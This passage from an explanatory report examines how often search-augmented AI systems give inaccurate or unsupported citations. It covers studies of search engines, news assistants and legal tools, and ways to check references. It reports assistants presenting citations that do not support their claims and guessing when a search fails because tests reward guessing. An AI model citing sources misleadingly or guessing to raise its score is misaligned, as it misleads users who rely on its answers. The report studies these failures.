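An engine needs both high recall and high precision. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, its recall would be high, but most of its citations would be useless. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. A reader who followed the links could therefore fully confirm only about half of what the engines wrote. The other sentences weren't necessarily false, because a true sentence can lack a good citation.

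One answer repeated the false claim from Bard's advertisement that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and cited a NASA page. The page was about the telescope confirming *its* first such planet. The wording differs by only a word or two, so someone who looked at the page's title might think it confirmed the claim.

Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues think this is because some engines copied their sources closely. Copied text nearly always matches the page it came from but often doesn't answer the question. The study covered only four engines, so the pattern may not hold for others.

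Poor citations were still common in 2025. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to the EBU's summary (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

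Gemini raised these averages considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers and, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC, serious sourcing problems in 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems and about 17% for serious sourcing problems.

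The 45% includes true answers with poor sourcing, so it is not a rate of fabrication. The 20% is closer to one, though some of those answers were only out of date. The journalists may have been strict because they were judging how other companies' products used their own employers' work, but they knew the stories well enough to notice mistakes most users would miss.

ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that the rate of significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37%. The 37% figure is presumably for the BBC's part of the new study, because the rate for the whole study was 45%.

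### When the search finds the wrong thing

Legal research tools should have an easier task than a general search engine, because they search collections of real laws and court decisions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. That claim could be true if every link leads to a real document, even if the answer misstates what the document says.

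Magesh and colleagues tested three AI legal research tools that draw on legal databases on more than 200 questions in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in at least 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database.

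Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw 42%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in at least 17% of its answers, but this rate is misleadingly low because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning it refused or failed to give proper citations. Among its complete answers, more than 40% were hallucinations, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Most search software looks for text that resembles the query, but similar text isn't always relevant. When asked for notable opinions by a judge named Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a case called *Luther v. Locke*, apparently because the names matched. A search may also return a decision that comes from another jurisdiction or has since been overturned. Asked another question, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the US Supreme Court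 overruled in 2022.

Sometimes no document contains the answer, because a legal question is new or rests on a mistake. One question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI accepted this premise and added more false information about the case. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

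These rates are from 2024, and the companies have probably changed their tools since then. But better language models alone would not solve the problem of choosing the right document.

### Wrong, joking and machine-written pages

An answer can match its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged both answers plausible and supported. Across *TruthfulQA*, they found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative.

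Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation can make this worse. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that an energy drink does not make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. It did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because many pages debunk the myth that it is only 10%. The news assistants made similar mistakes in 2025. According to ASIS, some of their answers presented satire or opinion as fact.

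The page may also come from another language model. If a chatbot invents a birth month for Edith Marlow and someone publishes it, another chatbot can find the page and cite it. Liu and colleagues' measures would count that citation as accurate, because the page does support the sentence. If several websites copy the claim, they may look like independent sources. The Google Scholar entries for nonexistent papers could mislead a model with search just as they mislead a careful author.

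### Retrieved facts mixed with remembered ones

A model given a document can still draw on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues describe a legal rule that applies only in special circumstances and conflicts with a more general one. The training text may mention the general rule far more often, so the model may state that rule even if the document gives the exception.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested for this kind of reliance on memory in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which had to use web search. They asked about famous papers, papers with few citations, and recent papers from 2025 or 2026. If search compensated for gaps in memory, the models would have done about equally well on all three groups. The models got 83.6% of the details right overall, but their accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower on the recent papers than on the famous ones.

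Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even though they could search, but that is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that difference, because the model's stated knowledge ended in October 2024, before any of these papers appeared. The newest papers were probably harder to find because search engines had not yet indexed them properly.

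The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with search got 50.9% of references completely right, compared with 31.8% for the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested without search. Search may not be the main reason, because Rao and Callison-Burch also gave their models each paper's title and first author, while Topaz and colleagues' models had to find a suitable paper.

Readers usually can't tell which parts of an answer came from a page and which the model supplied from memory. A reference with a single link might combine the correct title from a search result with co-authors the model filled in.

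### Does search remove the reward for guessing?

Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests still reward a guess when the search fails. To see how much this matters, suppose a model answers many questions like the one about Marlow's birth month. The search finds the answer 90% of the time, and the model reports it correctly in 95% of those cases. When the search finds nothing, a guess has a 9% chance of being right.

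| When the search finds nothing, the model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| abstains | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |

The model that guesses makes three times as many errors but scores higher on a test that counts only right answers. With search, guessing raises the score on these questions by less than one point, compared with the nine points it would add without search. A developer who trains the model to abstain after a failed search therefore gives up very little accuracy.

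Search should also make it easier for a model to learn when to abstain. It is hard to detect that a fact is missing from the weights, but after a failed search the context contains a page without the answer, or no page at all. GopherCite's results support this. Declining questions based on a reward model, which compared each claim with its quotation, worked better than declining them based on the probabilities the language model assigned to its own answers.

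Better scoring would not prevent every error, though. The 4.5% of wrong answers in the second row come from questions where the search worked but the model misreported the page. The model may be quite confident in those answers, or when the page itself is wrong, so a penalty for guessing would not necessarily make it abstain.

### Checks that work

The most reliable checks use ordinary software, rather than a language model, to do the comparison. For a reference, software can check whether the DOI or other identifier leads to a real paper. It also has to compare the title and authors, in case the identifier belongs to a different paper. This catches papers that don't exist, but doesn't show whether a real paper supports the claim it's cited for.

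A model doesn't need to write the reference for a paper that exists. Rao and Callison-Burch built a program, clibib, that takes an identifier and fetches the publisher's record through Zotero, a reference manager. They had models search and write references as usual, then had the references revised to match the fetched records. The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors in 0.8% of cases. When the models could instead call clibib while searching, the improvement was smaller and the rate of new errors was 4.8%.

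The test may favour clibib somewhat, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used it to build their answer key, though they checked the key against other databases. Lookups can also fail. While preparing the test, they got valid records from clibib for 84.4% of the paper versions they looked up, but for only 49.4% in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. PubMed is another source of records for biomedical papers.

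Quotations are just as easy to check. Software, or a reader using the browser's "find" command, can search the cited page for the exact words. GopherCite's language model produced exact quotations only about 75% of the time after its first round of training, until the software restricted it to text from the page. An exact match proves that the words are there, but not that they represent the page fairly or support the claim, as the poem about the rugby match shows.

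Someone still has to read the cited passage to check that it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues' annotators asked whether it would be right to say "According to the cited pages", followed by the sentence from the answer. Checking a short quotation is much quicker than checking a link to a long page. But some true claims have no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a reader could confirm only by checking every president's occupations.
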